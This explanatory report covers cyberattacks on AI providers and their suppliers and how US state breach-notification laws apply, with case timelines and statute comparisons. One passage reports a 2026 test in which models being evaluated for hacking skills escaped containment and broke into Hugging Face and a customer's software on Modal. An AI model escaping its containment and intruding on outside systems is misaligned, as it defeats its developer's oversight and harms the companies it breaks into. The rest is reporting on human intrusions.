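# Cyber attacks on AI providers and the duty to report them

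## What AI providers hold and what a breach notice is

An AI provider is a company that develops AI models, hosts them for others, or supplies the computing or data they run on. Providers keep ordinary business records, such as customers' names, invoices and passwords. They also hold things that few other businesses have, including the text of millions of private conversations and models that cost a great deal to build. Intruders have reached both kinds of material. A provider that loses data this way may have to send a breach notice, which tells someone outside the company what happened and what the intruder took. In the United States this duty comes mostly from state statutes, the oldest from 2002. Their drafters had identity theft in mind, so the duty depends on whether the intruder took Social Security numbers, bank details or similar items. The theft of an AI model may not require notice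 under these statutes.

### The companies behind one chatbot request

Suppose an employee of an accounting firm types a question into ChatGPT Business, the version of the chatbot that OpenAI sells to companies. OpenAI is a model developer, meaning that it trained the model that will answer, but the question also passes through other companies. OpenAI's *Sub-processor list*, updated in June 2026, names the suppliers that handle customers' data on its behalf and suggests a likely route. Okta checks the employee's login. Cloudflare, whose network carries web traffic, handles the connection at the data center closest to the user. The model itself probably runs on the machines of a cloud company, which rents out computers and storage. OpenAI lists six such companies, including Microsoft, Amazon and CoreWeave. Snowflake supplies a data warehouse, which stores records for later analysis. If OpenAI's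 models flag the question as a violation of its policies, OpenAI may share a sample with moderators at TaskUs in the Philippines or at Accenture. The accounting firm agreed to this in advance, because OpenAI's *Data processing addendum* contains a general authorization for the suppliers on the list.

Users often reach a developer's model through another company. According to its *Subprocessor List*, Zed, which makes a code editor, sends users' prompts to models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI, and uses Baseten for a feature that predicts the programmer's next edit. Baseten is an inference host, which means it sells inference (running a finished model to get an answer) to companies that would rather not run the machines themselves. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) found a similar arrangement in the supplier list of another code editor, Cursor, which ran its own custom models on the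 inference host Fireworks and used the large developers' models for the rest.

Contracts can change who is responsible to whom, even when the data takes the same path. If a Zed user connects a personal account with a model developer, the user deals with the developer directly, and the developer is no longer Zed's supplier for prompts sent through that account. If a breach at the developer exposed those prompts, the developer would presumably have to notify the user, not Zed.

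Model-hosting platforms, data-labeling firms and analytics vendors also hold things worth stealing, though they take no part in answering users' questions. Developers use Hugging Face, the best-known model-hosting platform, to publish models and datasets and download other people's. A data-labeling firm pays people to write sample answers, rank a model's replies or tag images, so it holds its client's unreleased training material and records about its workers. An analytics vendor measures how people use a website, as Mixpanel did for the site where programmers manage their OpenAI accounts.

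Some companies that handle data do not store it. Cursor distinguishes between suppliers that only see customers' code, such as Cloudflare, and those that also store it, such as Amazon's cloud. An intruder who breaks in a week after the data was handled can copy only what was stored. Some OpenAI customers have zero data retention for requests sent by their own software, and OpenAI does not use Snowflake to process those requests.

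### What a thief can take

| Asset | Who usually holds it | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Account and billing data | Nearly every provider, plus analytics and support vendors | Account holders, through fraud and deceptive messages |
| Conversations | Model developers, app makers, some inference hosts and cloud companies | Users, their employers, and people they wrote about |
| Credentials (passwords, access keys) | Nearly every provider | The customer whose account the thief uses |
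| Training data | Model developers, data-labeling firms, hosting platforms | People whose details are in it, the workers who made it, and the company that paid for it |
| Model weights | Model developers and whoever runs or stores models for them | The developer, and possibly strangers if the thief misuses the model |
| Design secrets | Mainly model developers | The developer and its investors |

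Stolen account data makes phishing easier, although it looks harmless next to the rest of the table and companies tend to describe its loss that way. Phishing messages impersonate a trusted sender to extract a password or a payment, and a thief who knows that someone has an OpenAI account can write a much more convincing fake message from OpenAI. The dataset that an attacker copied from Mixpanel in November 2025 held names, email addresses, approximate locations and account identifiers, but no chats, passwords or payment details. In *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025), OpenAI still warned users to expect phishing.

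The harm from a stolen conversation depends on what the user typed. In November 2026, Notion, which makes a workplace app, learned that intruders at Fireworks had gained access to some Notion customers' AI chats. Most of the transcripts had no label identifying the author. Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) still advised affected customers to treat the contents as exposed and to replace any passwords or access keys they had pasted into a chat. An unlabeled transcript can also identify its author if the author mentions a name or an employer.

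Stolen credentials can cost their owner money even when no one's identity is stolen. An access key, or API key, is a string of characters that lets software use a model at the key owner's expense. Criminals steal these keys and resell the access, which security researchers call LLMjacking. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reported that Google's investigators had found fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day in some cases, and that charges had reached $1 million at some organizations before anyone cut off the access.

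Model weights are the numbers a model learned in training, and anyone with a full copy and suitable hardware can run the model. Developers may hold the weights themselves, but companies also train and run their models on rented machines. Yang Liang (2026) reported in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, for the Chinese news site DoNews, that what intruders reached at Fireworks included fragments of datasets and unfinished model weights belonging to a small number of its customers. A developer can therefore lose part of a model through a break-in at another company.

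Design secrets are the plans, code and unpublished methods behind a model. Rival companies and foreign governments want them, but losing them may not harm any customers.

### Attack, intrusion, breach and safety incident

The law distinguishes between these words, although news reports use them almost interchangeably. An attack is an attempt, and most attempts fail. Skinner (2003), in *California's Database Breach Notification Security Act*, cited a security firm's estimate that the average US company was attacked thirty times a week. An intrusion is a successful attack, in which somebody gets into a system without permission.

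According to Skinner, a "security breach" in the everyday technical sense is a successful attack that acquires or corrupts any kind of information on a system. State statutes use the term more narrowly, to mean the unauthorized acquisition of computerized personal information (in some states, access is enough), and they define "personal information" as a short list of data types. Someone who broke into a developer's network and copied only a model's weights would have committed a serious intrusion without causing a security breach in this legal sense.

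Data can also go missing without an intrusion. In 2006 a thief stole a hard drive containing the personal data of 26.5 million veterans from the home of a Department of Veterans Affairs employee, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Security Breach Notification Laws* (2012). Insiders can also cause breaches. Skinner wrote in 2003 that most breaches up to then had come from within organizations, often from employees who went beyond the access their jobs gave them.

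A safety incident is about an AI model's behavior or the danger it poses, and can happen without any data being stolen. For example, a model could cause one by evading its developer's controls during a test. The categories can overlap. ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026) describes how, in July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models, including one it had not released, when they got past their containment and reached the public internet. They broke into Hugging Face and, Fortune (2026) confirmed, into a customer's software running on Modal, a cloud platform for AI work. This was an intrusion for the affected companies and a safety incident for OpenAI. Whether it was also a security breach under state law depends on what personal information the models obtained.

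### Who a notice is for

A breach notice can have four audiences, each of which can use it differently: the people whose data the intruder took, the breached company's business customers, a government body, and investors or the public.

People affected by a breach can protect themselves better if they act early. They can change a password, cancel a card, or ask a credit bureau to freeze their file so that a thief cannot easily open accounts in their name.

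A business customer can disconnect its systems from a breached provider. Notion disconnected from Fireworks by the morning after the first warning and deleted its data there a day later. A business customer usually also has its own users to notify, which takes time. Mixpanel noticed an intruder on November 9, 2025, and gave OpenAI the affected dataset on November 25. OpenAI published its account the next day, while it was still notifying users. Those users had no contract with Mixpanel, and many had probably never heard of it.

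Government bodies can investigate, sue, and compare one report with another. The advocacy group Privacy Rights Clearinghouse surveyed the laws in force on January 1, 2026, for *Data Breach Notification Laws* (2026). It found that 36 of 51 jurisdictions (the states and the District of Columbia) require a report to the attorney general or another state agency. Only 21 publish the reports in searchable form, so in many places a report stays with the government.

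Investors want to know whether the company is worth less than they thought, and the public may want to know whether to trust it. A company can most easily avoid telling these two groups when an intruder takes secrets but no customer data. In 2023 a hacker got into an online forum for OpenAI's employees and learned internal secrets. According to GZERO Media's *Oh BTW, OpenAI got hacked and didn’t tell us*, which drew on reporting by the New York Times, OpenAI told its staff but made no public announcement.

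### From California to fifty states

Breach notification began with an April 2002 break-in by an unknown attacker at the Stephen P. Teale Data Center. The government center stored payroll records for the state of California, including the names and Social Security numbers of all 265,000 state employees. Staff found the intrusion on May 7 during routine maintenance, and the employees heard about it on May 21. According to Skinner, the server stood outside the center's firewall and lacked a software patch that would have stopped the attack. The center's director could not say for certain whether the attacker had taken anything. A police task force had told the center to keep quiet during the investigation.

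State senator Steve Peace held a hearing in June and rewrote his pending bill, Senate Bill 1386, to deal with the problem. Legislators suspected that breaches like the Teale case usually stayed hidden. In a comment that Skinner quoted, a committee wrote that "all too often events of this sort go completely unreported" and blamed embarrassment and the fear of losing business. Some industry groups objected that the bill would be expensive and would alarm people needlessly. It passed 78 to 0 in the Assembly and 39 to 0 in the Senate, according to Plural Policy's *SB 1386* page, and the governor signed it on September 25, 2002.

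The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1386* (2002) required breach notices because identity theft was growing fast and victims had to act quickly to limit the damage. The Los Angeles County sheriff had received 1,932 identity theft cases in 2000, more than double the year before. From July 1, 2003, any business operating in California that owned or licensed computerized personal information had to tell California residents if an unauthorized person acquired their unencrypted information. A business that merely kept the data for someone else had to tell the owner immediately. The police could ask for a delay. A 2011 amendment added notice to the state attorney general and set out what a notice must contain, as reported in EPIC's *California Passes Updated Data Breach Legislation* (2011).

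Other states showed little interest in California's law until 2005. That February, ChoicePoint, a Georgia company that collected and sold information about consumers, disclosed that con artists had obtained the personal data of nearly 145,000 people. At first it told only the 35,000 who lived in California, the one state that required it to. It agreed to tell the others after attorneys general from 19 states pressed it, according to the Pew Charitable Trusts' *California Law on ID Theft Seen as Model* (2005). The head of California's privacy office said that without the state's law, "They wouldn't necessarily have been telling anybody." The number of victims later rose to more than 163,000, and ChoicePoint paid $15 million in penalties and redress to settle charges by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC).

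The case was awkward for legislators in other states, because their residents had been the last to hear. Twenty-two states passed notification laws in 2005 alone, according to Roll Call's *What's a Data Breach?* (2015). By January 2012, 46 states had them, and Texas had amended its law to require companies doing business there, from September 2012, to notify even residents of the four states without one. South Dakota and Alabama were the last states to pass one, a week apart in March 2018, according to McDonald Hopkins' *50 out of 50*. *On the evolution of data breach reporting patterns and frequency* (2023) lists similar laws in the District of Columbia, Guam, Puerto Rico and the Virgin Islands. Most of these laws follow the California model, but they differ on what data they cover, how soon notice is due and whether a company may first assess the likelihood of harm. Businesses have long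 asked Congress to replace them with a single national rule. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved three bills on the subject in the 2011–2012 session, but none became law.

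## Break-ins at AI companies and their suppliers

Some intruders have broken into an AI company's own systems, while others have come in through a supplier or misused access that a company had granted for another purpose. As far as anyone has reported, the intruders in the cases below were people, unlike the AI agent described in Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Most of the dates come from the companies' own notices, and several companies revised their notices as the investigations went on.

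### Direct entry

In early 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's staff forum and took details about the design of its AI systems. OpenAI told its staff and board that April, but the public did not find out until July 2024, when the New York Times reported the breach. According to ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach*, which summarized the newspaper's reporting, OpenAI kept the breach quiet because the hacker had taken no customer or partner data and appeared to be an individual without ties to a government. The Times also reported that OpenAI did not tell the FBI.

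The first reason fits the purpose of breach notification, since no customer needed to change a password or watch a bank account. The second is weaker. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former technical program manager at OpenAI, argued that a state such as China could have got into the same system just as easily. OpenAI also judged on its own who the hacker was. A government agency might have agreed, but none had the chance to check. OpenAI had not confirmed the intrusion when ITPro wrote about it, so the public account rests on the newspaper's anonymous sources.

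Fireworks AI, the inference host that both Cursor and Notion used, published a notice within days of finding an intruder and later had to widen it. On October 6, 2026, the company discovered that someone was using its internal credentials without permission. The intruder had reached the settings of evaluation jobs, which customers run to test how well a model performs, and some customers had stored access keys in those settings. In its first bulletin, published on October 9, Fireworks said it had no evidence that the intruder had reached customers' models, datasets, training data or the requests they sent to models. David (2026) compared the notices from Fireworks and three of its customers in *Fireworks AI Breach*.

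By November 9, investigators from Unit 42, the incident-response team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, had found that the intruder also reached account and billing information. For a limited set of accounts, the intruder had reached "secrets, datasets and incomplete models", according to a Fireworks update quoted in Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). Secrets here are passwords and access keys. The billing records included addresses, invoices, account balances and logs of how much computing each customer had used, according to Yang. Fireworks does not store card numbers, so the intruder could not have taken those.

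The first bulletin may not have been careless, because three days into an investigation a company may have "no evidence" of something only because nobody has examined the relevant logs. But a customer that read the bulletin on October 9 and decided that its datasets were safe would have waited 31 days for a public correction, although Fireworks may have contacted some customers privately before then.

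Fireworks has not said how the intruder first obtained credentials or how many customers the intrusion affected, except that the number was "limited". Fireworks has more than 10,000 customers, so that could mean a dozen or several hundred. The company told law enforcement, and it linked the October 6 incident to a criminal group that steals and resells access to AI models. Greig described the group as well known and financially motivated. If the criminals mainly wanted keys, they may have copied the datasets and unfinished weights only because they were within reach, but they could still sell the material later.

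The news was also relevant to investors. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Fireworks was discussing new funding at a valuation of $30 billion to $40 billion, up from $17.5 billion in July.

Braintrust, which sells tools for evaluating AI models, handled a similar theft more simply in May 2026. It received a report of suspicious behavior on May 4 and emailed its customers on May 5, according to SecurityWeek. An intruder had got into one of its Amazon cloud accounts and had probably reached the keys its customers use for paid access to AI models. Braintrust advised every customer to replace those keys, without first working out which ones the intruder had seen. This must have caused some unnecessary work, but someone with a stolen key can run up large charges within hours, so spending a few days narrowing the list could have cost customers far more.

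### Entry through a supplier

According to OpenAI, its analytics vendor Mixpanel discovered an intrusion on November 9, 2025. OpenAI's users heard about it 17 days later. SiliconANGLE's *Mixpanel breach compromises some OpenAI API users' account data* (2025) dates the discovery to November 8 and adds that the attackers got in with a deceptive text message. Mixpanel told OpenAI early on that it was investigating, but handed over the affected dataset only 16 days after the discovery date OpenAI gives. OpenAI presumably could not tell which users to contact until it had the data, and it did not explain Mixpanel's delay.

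OpenAI revised its public post about the breach on December 19. The post had originally described the people affected as users of its API, the service through which programmers use its models. OpenAI added a limited number of ChatGPT users who had submitted help-center tickets or logged in to the programmers' website. The company said it had notified these people in November along with everyone else, but for more than three weeks the post did not match the emails. A ChatGPT user who checked the email against the post, which mentioned only API users and warned of phishing, might well have taken the email for a scam.

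OpenAI did not publish the number of people affected. It stopped using Mixpanel and began a wider review of its suppliers' security. Mixpanel claimed on its website at the time to have more than 29,000 customers, and according to SiliconANGLE it was unclear which other customers had lost data. If an affected company said nothing, its users would have had difficulty finding out that it was affected.

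Fireworks' second incident began on October 23, 2026, when intruders attacked a cloud provider that hosted its research and development machines. The next day they went through the provider to reach those machines and run software on them. Fireworks detected them the same day, and Yang reported that the company had seen no successful intrusion into its customer-facing systems since October 25. By then the intruders had reached billing information, invoices, payment histories and datasets. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the breach included tens of thousands of files, some containing customer data. Fireworks has not said how many files were involved or who was responsible.

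The public learned about this second intrusion 16 days after it happened, in the same November 9 update that widened the account of the first. The weak point was a company that Fireworks' customers had not hired and may not have known about, so even a customer that had carefully checked Fireworks' own security could have lost data.

Companies also depend on open-source software, which anyone may use and modify, usually without paying for it or signing a contract with its maintainers. In May 2026, the compromise of an open-source developer tool affected devices belonging to two OpenAI employees. OpenAI could press Mixpanel for a copy of the stolen data and end the business relationship when it was dissatisfied. A company has much less influence over volunteer maintainers, who often do not know who uses their tool and so cannot warn each user of a problem.

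### How Fireworks' customers told their own users

Uber, Cursor and Notion all traced thefts of data to Fireworks, but they told their users about them in very different ways.

On October 7, someone used compromised Fireworks credentials to open cloud storage that Uber had set up for its work with Fireworks. The intruder took images of driver's licenses, along with names, addresses, dates of birth and license numbers, according to Uber's filing in Iowa (Lilly, 2026, *Hackers Take Uber Data For A Ride, Stealing Nearly 150,000 Driver Licenses*). Fireworks had discovered the misuse the day before and had started to contain it, but at least one credential apparently still worked.

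Uber had set up alerts for this kind of event. None went off because the intruder was using the credentials of a company that was allowed access, according to a TechCrunch report reproduced in Slashdot's *Uber Says Hackers Stole Info On Nearly 150K Driver's Licenses* (2026). Uber therefore learned of the intrusion only when Fireworks told it on October 9. It then cut its data connections with Fireworks. By October 13 it had established that the intruder had reached people's personal information, and its notice to them is dated November 10. Uber, just one of the "limited number" of customers mentioned in Fireworks' bulletins, told Oregon's attorney general that it had notified 149,346 people.

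Claims Journal's *Uber Says US Drivers' License Data Stolen in Data Breach* (2026) reports that the notice on the California attorney general's website did not name Fireworks or list the kinds of data involved. TechCrunch reported both on November 13. Drivers could still act on the letter without knowing the supplier's name, because Uber offered free credit monitoring to anyone who enrolled within 90 days. Uber also said it had found no misuse of the data so far. The missing name mattered more to Fireworks' other customers, who could have learned from it that the intruder had used Fireworks' credentials to reach storage that a customer had built, and could have checked their own storage.

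On October 29 an attacker placed a malicious copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, in the marketplace where Cursor's users download extensions, and it stayed there for about eleven hours. The copy sent details of the user's computer to the attacker and tried to install a hidden way to log in later. Users got their first notice the same day. Cursor's *Security notice* said that at most 5,000 users were affected and that the remote login would fail on most machines, partly because the attacker's code contained errors. It also explained how to check and clean a computer, and warned that uninstalling the extension might not be enough.

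The October 29 notice did not explain how the attacker had got in, but Cursor did so on November 13. "An attacker obtained an access key we had issued to Fireworks," the company wrote in an update quoted in *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential* (Rojas, 2026). The key gave access to a shared store of records from coding agents, which are AI models that write and edit programs for a user. Cursor had kept these records, mostly from 2025, to train models. Some contained passwords or keys that Cursor had not removed. The attacker used them to get into some of Cursor's internal services and found another credential there for the marketplace.

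Radar Digital's *Cursor reveals origin of the attack on the Claude Code extension* (2026) reports that the attacker also reached old code that Cursor no longer used, some support data, email conversations and usage statistics. Cursor said that its production systems and its customers' code repositories were safe. It blocked the attacker's last known activity on November 1, three days after the first notice. Anyone who read only that notice would have thought the incident involved just a bad extension, but the attacker had also copied training data and entered the company's internal services.

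Cursor gave the scale of these thefts as percentages. Fewer than 0.01% of its customers had access keys exposed. The attacker reached agent records from fewer than 0.05% of the users who had not turned on Privacy Mode, a setting that keeps their code out of model training. Readers cannot work out the number of people affected from the percentage alone. If a million people were working without Privacy Mode, 0.05% would be 500 people, and if ten million were, it would be 5,000.

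Notion also gave a percentage, saying that the incident affected under 1% of its workspaces (the shared accounts in which a team keeps its documents). On November 2 Fireworks told Notion that intruders had accessed a small dataset, which turned out to contain only artificial test data. On November 6 Fireworks warned that real customer data might be involved, and on November 8 it confirmed the final dataset. Notion contacted the affected customers the next day. If Notion had notified customers after the first warning, it would have wrongly told them that none of their data was involved.

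Notion had sent the stolen chats to Fireworks to be sorted into categories for a feature called Insights, which helps companies understand how their employees use AI. Fireworks said that its inference service stores nothing by default and that it had no evidence of leaked prompts or answers. Both companies may be right if Notion supplied the transcripts as a stored dataset rather than as ordinary requests. A Notion customer who had read that Fireworks stores nothing by default could easily have missed that distinction.

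Notion let affected customers read the exposed transcripts inside their own workspaces. This was probably more useful than any description of the data, because only the customer would recognize a pasted password or the name of an unannounced product. Notion did not say which of Fireworks' two incidents had exposed the chats.

It is also unclear whether the same people were behind all three thefts. Uber, Cursor and Notion each pointed to Fireworks, but, as David noted, no public statement confirms that a single intrusion led to all three.

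### Misused access

In April 2026 a small group gained unauthorized access to Mythos, a model that Anthropic had restricted to selected companies and nonprofits. Mythos was unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws in software, which was Anthropic's stated reason for restricting it. Bloomberg made the incident public. A later Tom's Hardware article, *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*, explained that one member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor, used their existing access to some of Anthropic's services to reach Mythos, and then let colleagues in.

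The group also had to find the restricted model online, and guessed its location from what they knew about how Anthropic had named earlier models. Part of that knowledge came from data stolen from Mercor, a company that recruits people to give feedback on AI models. The thieves had reached Mercor through LiteLLM, a compromised open-source tool for sending requests to different companies' models. The stolen data also included personal information about Mercor's candidates, who could protect themselves once they heard about the theft, but Anthropic needed to be told what the data revealed about its systems.

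The group reportedly used Mythos for simple tasks such as making websites, and avoided questions about hacking so that Anthropic would not notice them. If that is accurate, the direct harm was small. Tom's Hardware did not report that anyone had copied the model's weights. Without a copy, the group would lose access once Anthropic shut it out. But Anthropic had restricted Mythos because people might misuse it, and for some time it did not control who could use it. A group with worse intentions could have had the same access.

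According to Bloomberg, the group got in on the day Anthropic announced Mythos's limited release. Reports of the case do not give the date Anthropic discovered the access, and they rely heavily on the group's own account. The group used a restricted model without permission, so it has an obvious reason to describe that use as harmless, and only Anthropic's records could confirm that it was.

### Cloud companies

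A break-in at a cloud company could also expose the AI companies that rent its machines. The best-known recent cases involved Microsoft and Snowflake, which both handle data for OpenAI, though the attackers did not target AI models.

In May 2023, hackers whom Microsoft calls Storm-0558 and traced to China began reading email that Microsoft hosted for other organizations. They posed as legitimate users with a stolen signing key, which is secret data that Microsoft's systems use to confirm a user's identity. Microsoft learned of the break-in from the US State Department, which noticed something odd in its email logs and told the company on June 16. Microsoft published its first account 25 days later, on July 11, and put the number of affected organizations at about 25. The hackers took around 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

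Microsoft took much longer to correct its explanation of the theft. In a September 2023 post, it wrote that the key had probably leaked when a system crashed and saved a copy of its memory. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel that investigated the case, found that Microsoft had no evidence for this. Microsoft amended the post in March 2024, after the board repeatedly asked about it. Microsoft still did not know how the hackers had obtained the key.

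Another group, which Microsoft calls Midnight Blizzard and attributes to Russia's foreign intelligence service, got into Microsoft's corporate email in late November 2023. Microsoft detected the intrusion on January 12, 2024, and announced it a week later, saying that the hackers had read emails of senior leaders and of employees on its security and legal teams. At that point it had no evidence that they had reached customers' systems, source code or AI systems. In March it reported that they had used information from the stolen emails to get into some of its source code and internal systems. As at Fireworks, the first notice came quickly but was incomplete.

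In 2024, criminals stole data that organizations had stored with Snowflake, a cloud company. Snowflake said that nobody had broken into its own systems. The criminals had collected its customers' passwords, mostly from infected computers, and used them on accounts that did not require a second proof of identity. Snowflake and Mandiant, a security company that investigated the thefts, notified about 165 organizations that their data might be at risk. Each organization then had to decide what to tell its own customers. Live Nation, which owns Ticketmaster, identified suspicious activity on May 20 and reported it to investors on May 31. AT&T learned on April 19 that hackers claimed to have its call records, and told the public on July 12, after the Justice Department had twice approved a delay. The stolen files listed calls and texts by nearly all of AT&T's mobile customers over about six months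 of 2022.

Smaller cloud companies have had break-ins since. On August 27, 2026, an attacker read part of the main database at Zeabur, which hosts software for programmers. Lin (2026) wrote in *August 2026 security incident* that the data included account information, database passwords and customers' keys for outside services, and acknowledged gaps in how Zeabur had stored its own credentials. If any of those keys were for AI models, criminals who resell access could use them. Vercel (2026), which hosts websites and apps, reported an intrusion into some of its internal systems in April 2026. It told law enforcement and finished its repairs on October 16, about six months later. A company that waited for an investigation to end before telling anyone could leave its customers uninformed for months.

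### From discovery to notice

The table shows the number of days from when the breached company discovered the intrusion to when the affected customers or the public heard about it. Where a supplier lost the data, the count starts when the supplier discovered the intrusion, because the delay for the affected people began then.

| What the intruder took or gained | Case | Discovery | Notice | Days |
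|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access keys | Braintrust | May 4, 2026 | May 5, 2026 | 1 |
| Access keys | Fireworks, first incident | October 6, 2026 | October 9, 2026 | 3 |
| Billing data, datasets, unfinished weights | Fireworks, later findings about the first incident | October 6, 2026 | November 9, 2026 | 34 |
| Billing data, datasets | Fireworks, second incident | October 24, 2026 | November 9, 2026 | 16 |
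| Details of users' computers | Cursor's marketplace | October 29, 2026 | October 29, 2026 | 0 |
| Conversations | Notion, through Fireworks | October 6 or 24, 2026 | November 9, 2026 | 34 or 16 |
| Names, email addresses, locations | OpenAI, through Mixpanel | November 9, 2025 | November 26, 2025 | 17 |
| Driver's licenses | Uber, through Fireworks | October 6, 2026 | November 10, 2026 | 35 |
| Call and text records | AT&T, through its Snowflake account | April 19, 2024 | July 12, 2024 | 84 |
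| Customers' email | Microsoft, Storm-0558 | June 16, 2023 | July 11, 2023 | 25 |
| Microsoft's own email | Microsoft, Midnight Blizzard | January 12, 2024 | January 19, 2024 | 7 |
| Design secrets | OpenAI's staff forum | By April 2023 | None; press report in July 2024 | – |
| Use of a restricted model | Anthropic's Mythos | Not reported | Press report in April 2026 | – |

Companies gave notice fastest when customers had to act at once, such as by replacing a key or cleaning a computer. Notice of personal data thefts took weeks, probably because a company has to find out whose details are in a dataset before it can write to them. Fireworks told Uber after three days, and Uber told the drivers 32 days later, for a total of 35 days. These are only impressions because there are so few cases, and AT&T's figure includes a delay that the government approved.

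An intruder can have had a long time inside even when the table shows a short delay. Microsoft announced the Midnight Blizzard intrusion within a week of finding it, but the hackers had been in its systems for about seven weeks by then.

The table also leaves out intrusions that nobody noticed. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so a company can have data stolen without noticing. Uber's alerts did not go off, and Microsoft learned of the Storm-0558 intrusion from a customer. A company with good monitoring will find more intrusions and may have more to disclose. The table therefore does not show which companies are least secure, and a company's absence from it is not evidence of safety.

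Other companies may have discovered a theft and kept quiet, most likely when it involved only design secrets or model weights. The intrusion into OpenAI's forum became public only because people who knew about it spoke to a newspaper. The disclosed cases give no way to estimate how many others there are, if any.

Claims by supposed thieves are a poor substitute for company notices. In June 2026, someone offered for sale what they said was a large set of Notion's data. According to *Security update (July '26)* (Pyykonen, 2026), Notion investigated with outside help and concluded that the material was fabricated.

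## What state law counts as a breach

Whether a company had to notify anyone of these thefts depends on what the intruder took and where the affected people live. Each state's statute protects that state's residents, so a provider with users across the country may have to apply dozens of statutes to a single intrusion. The questions are much the same under each: whether the data was computerized, whether it was on the statute's list of personal information, whether the intruder acquired it or only had access to it, and whether it was encrypted and the key stayed safe. In many states, the duty also depends on whether the breach is likely to harm anyone.

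California's rules for businesses are in section 1798.82 of its Civil Code, and New York's are in section 899-aa of its General Business Law. Neither state lets a company leave a hack unreported because it thinks harm is unlikely, but Oklahoma, whose revised statute took effect in January 2026, does.

### Computerized data

The California and New York statutes apply only to computerized data. According to Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, nine states extend the duty to paper records, and two more have partial or varying coverage. Alaska's statute, one of the nine, covers information in any form and counts photocopying or faxing a record as acquiring it.

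Whether a state's law covers paper records will rarely decide a case, because AI providers keep almost everything on computers. It could matter to a data-labeling firm that keeps photocopies of its workers' identity cards.

### The list of personal information

California Civil Code section 1798.82 covers two kinds of personal information. One is a person's last name and first name or initial, together with a sensitive item such as a Social Security number. The other is a username or email address, together with a password or security question and answer that would give access to an online account. These login details count even when nothing shows whose account it is.

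New York's definition, in the New York State Legislature's *Notification; person without valid authorization has acquired private information* (2025), covers a sensitive item combined with any "name, number, personal mark, or other identifier" that can identify the person. An email address or account number might therefore be enough in New York where California would require the person's name. Neither definition covers an identifier without a sensitive item.

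The lists have grown since 2002. California's began with Social Security numbers, driver's license and state ID numbers, and financial account details. Medical information was already on the list when *SB 34* (California Legislature, 2015) added data from cameras that read license plates. The California Legislature (2019) added passport numbers, other government ID numbers, and certain biometric data, such as fingerprints. *Assembly Bill No. 825* (California Legislature, 2021) added genetic data. New York did not add medical and health insurance information until 2025.

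Coverage varies among other states. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse found that 24 of the 51 jurisdictions explicitly cover medical information and 22 cover biometric data. So in about half the country, a thief could take a list of named people and their diagnoses without triggering the state's breach statute. A hospital would still have duties under federal health privacy law, but that law usually doesn't apply to a chatbot company.

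Oklahoma passed its statute in 2008 and, according to LexBlog, did not change it until Senate Bill 626 took effect on January 1, 2026. According to Constangy's *All about Oklahoma’s Security Breach Notification Act’s newest reform*, the bill expanded the covered data to include biometric data, a wider range of government identification numbers, and electronic identifiers that open a financial account when combined with a code or password. It did not add medical information or logins for ordinary online accounts.

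California, New York and Oklahoma all now list Social Security numbers, driver's license numbers, biometric data used to identify someone, and card numbers taken with the code needed to use them. They differ on several other items.

| Item | California | New York | Oklahoma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passport number | Listed | Not listed | Probably covered as a government identification number |
| Account or card number without a code | Not listed | Listed if the number alone gives access to the account | Not listed |
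| Medical and health insurance information | Listed | Listed | Not listed |
| Genetic data | Listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| License-plate-reader data | Listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| Login and password | Listed for any online account | Listed for any online account | Listed only for a financial account |

### Acquired or merely accessed

California requires notice when an unauthorized person has acquired personal information or the company reasonably believes one has. In New York, unauthorized access alone triggers the duty, according to Troutman Pepper's *New York* (2022). The state added access to its definition in 2019 through the New York State Legislature's *Stop Hacks and Improve Electronic Data Security Act*. Oklahoma's definition requires both "access and acquisition", according to Perkins Coie's *Security Breach Notification Chart*.

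Under New York's statute, someone has probably accessed information if there are signs that they viewed, used or altered it. They have probably acquired it if they have the device it was on, have downloaded or copied it, or have used it to open fraudulent accounts.

Suppose an intruder logs in to a data-labeling firm's database, scrolls through workers' names and Social Security numbers, and logs out. The firm must notify any of those workers who live in New York. In California, the firm could argue that the intruder viewed the records without acquiring them. The workers could respond that the records had to reach the intruder's computer to appear on its screen, and that a screenshot would leave no trace in the firm's logs. The workers' argument seems stronger, particularly since a reasonable belief that the records were acquired is enough to require notice. The California case would be harder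 if an intruder corrupted a dataset without copying it. New York treats altering information as a sign of access.

Companies' notices often use words that match neither legal term. Greig quotes Fireworks as writing that its second intrusion "led to additional customer data impact". A customer cannot tell from "impact" whether the intruder opened, copied or damaged a file. If the file contained personal information about Californians, that difference could decide whether they are entitled to a notice.

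Both statutes make an exception for employees and agents who obtain information in good faith for the company's purposes. A contractor who reviews flagged chats for OpenAI does not cause a breach by reading about a named user's illness. If the contractor copied the chat to show to friends, the exception would not apply.

### Encryption and the key

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the key can read it. In California, a company that loses encrypted personal information must give notice only if an unauthorized person also acquired the key or security credential, and the company reasonably believes the key or credential could make the data readable. New York has a similar rule, which applies if the intruder accessed or acquired the key. Encrypting only the names would not help a company in California, because the definition applies if either the name or the sensitive item is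 unencrypted.

This exemption works well for a lost laptop or stolen hard drive, but it offers much less protection when an intruder has a valid credential, because cloud storage services commonly encrypt files on their disks and decrypt them for anyone who logs in with permission. The intruder who opened Uber's storage with Fireworks' credentials could presumably read the driver's licenses whether or not the disks were encrypted. Uber would owe notice whether a lawyer described the intruder as acquiring unencrypted information or as acquiring encrypted information and the credential that unlocked it.

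An inference host normally has to decrypt a prompt before the model can process it. While the readable text is in the host's memory, an intruder on that machine might be able to copy it.

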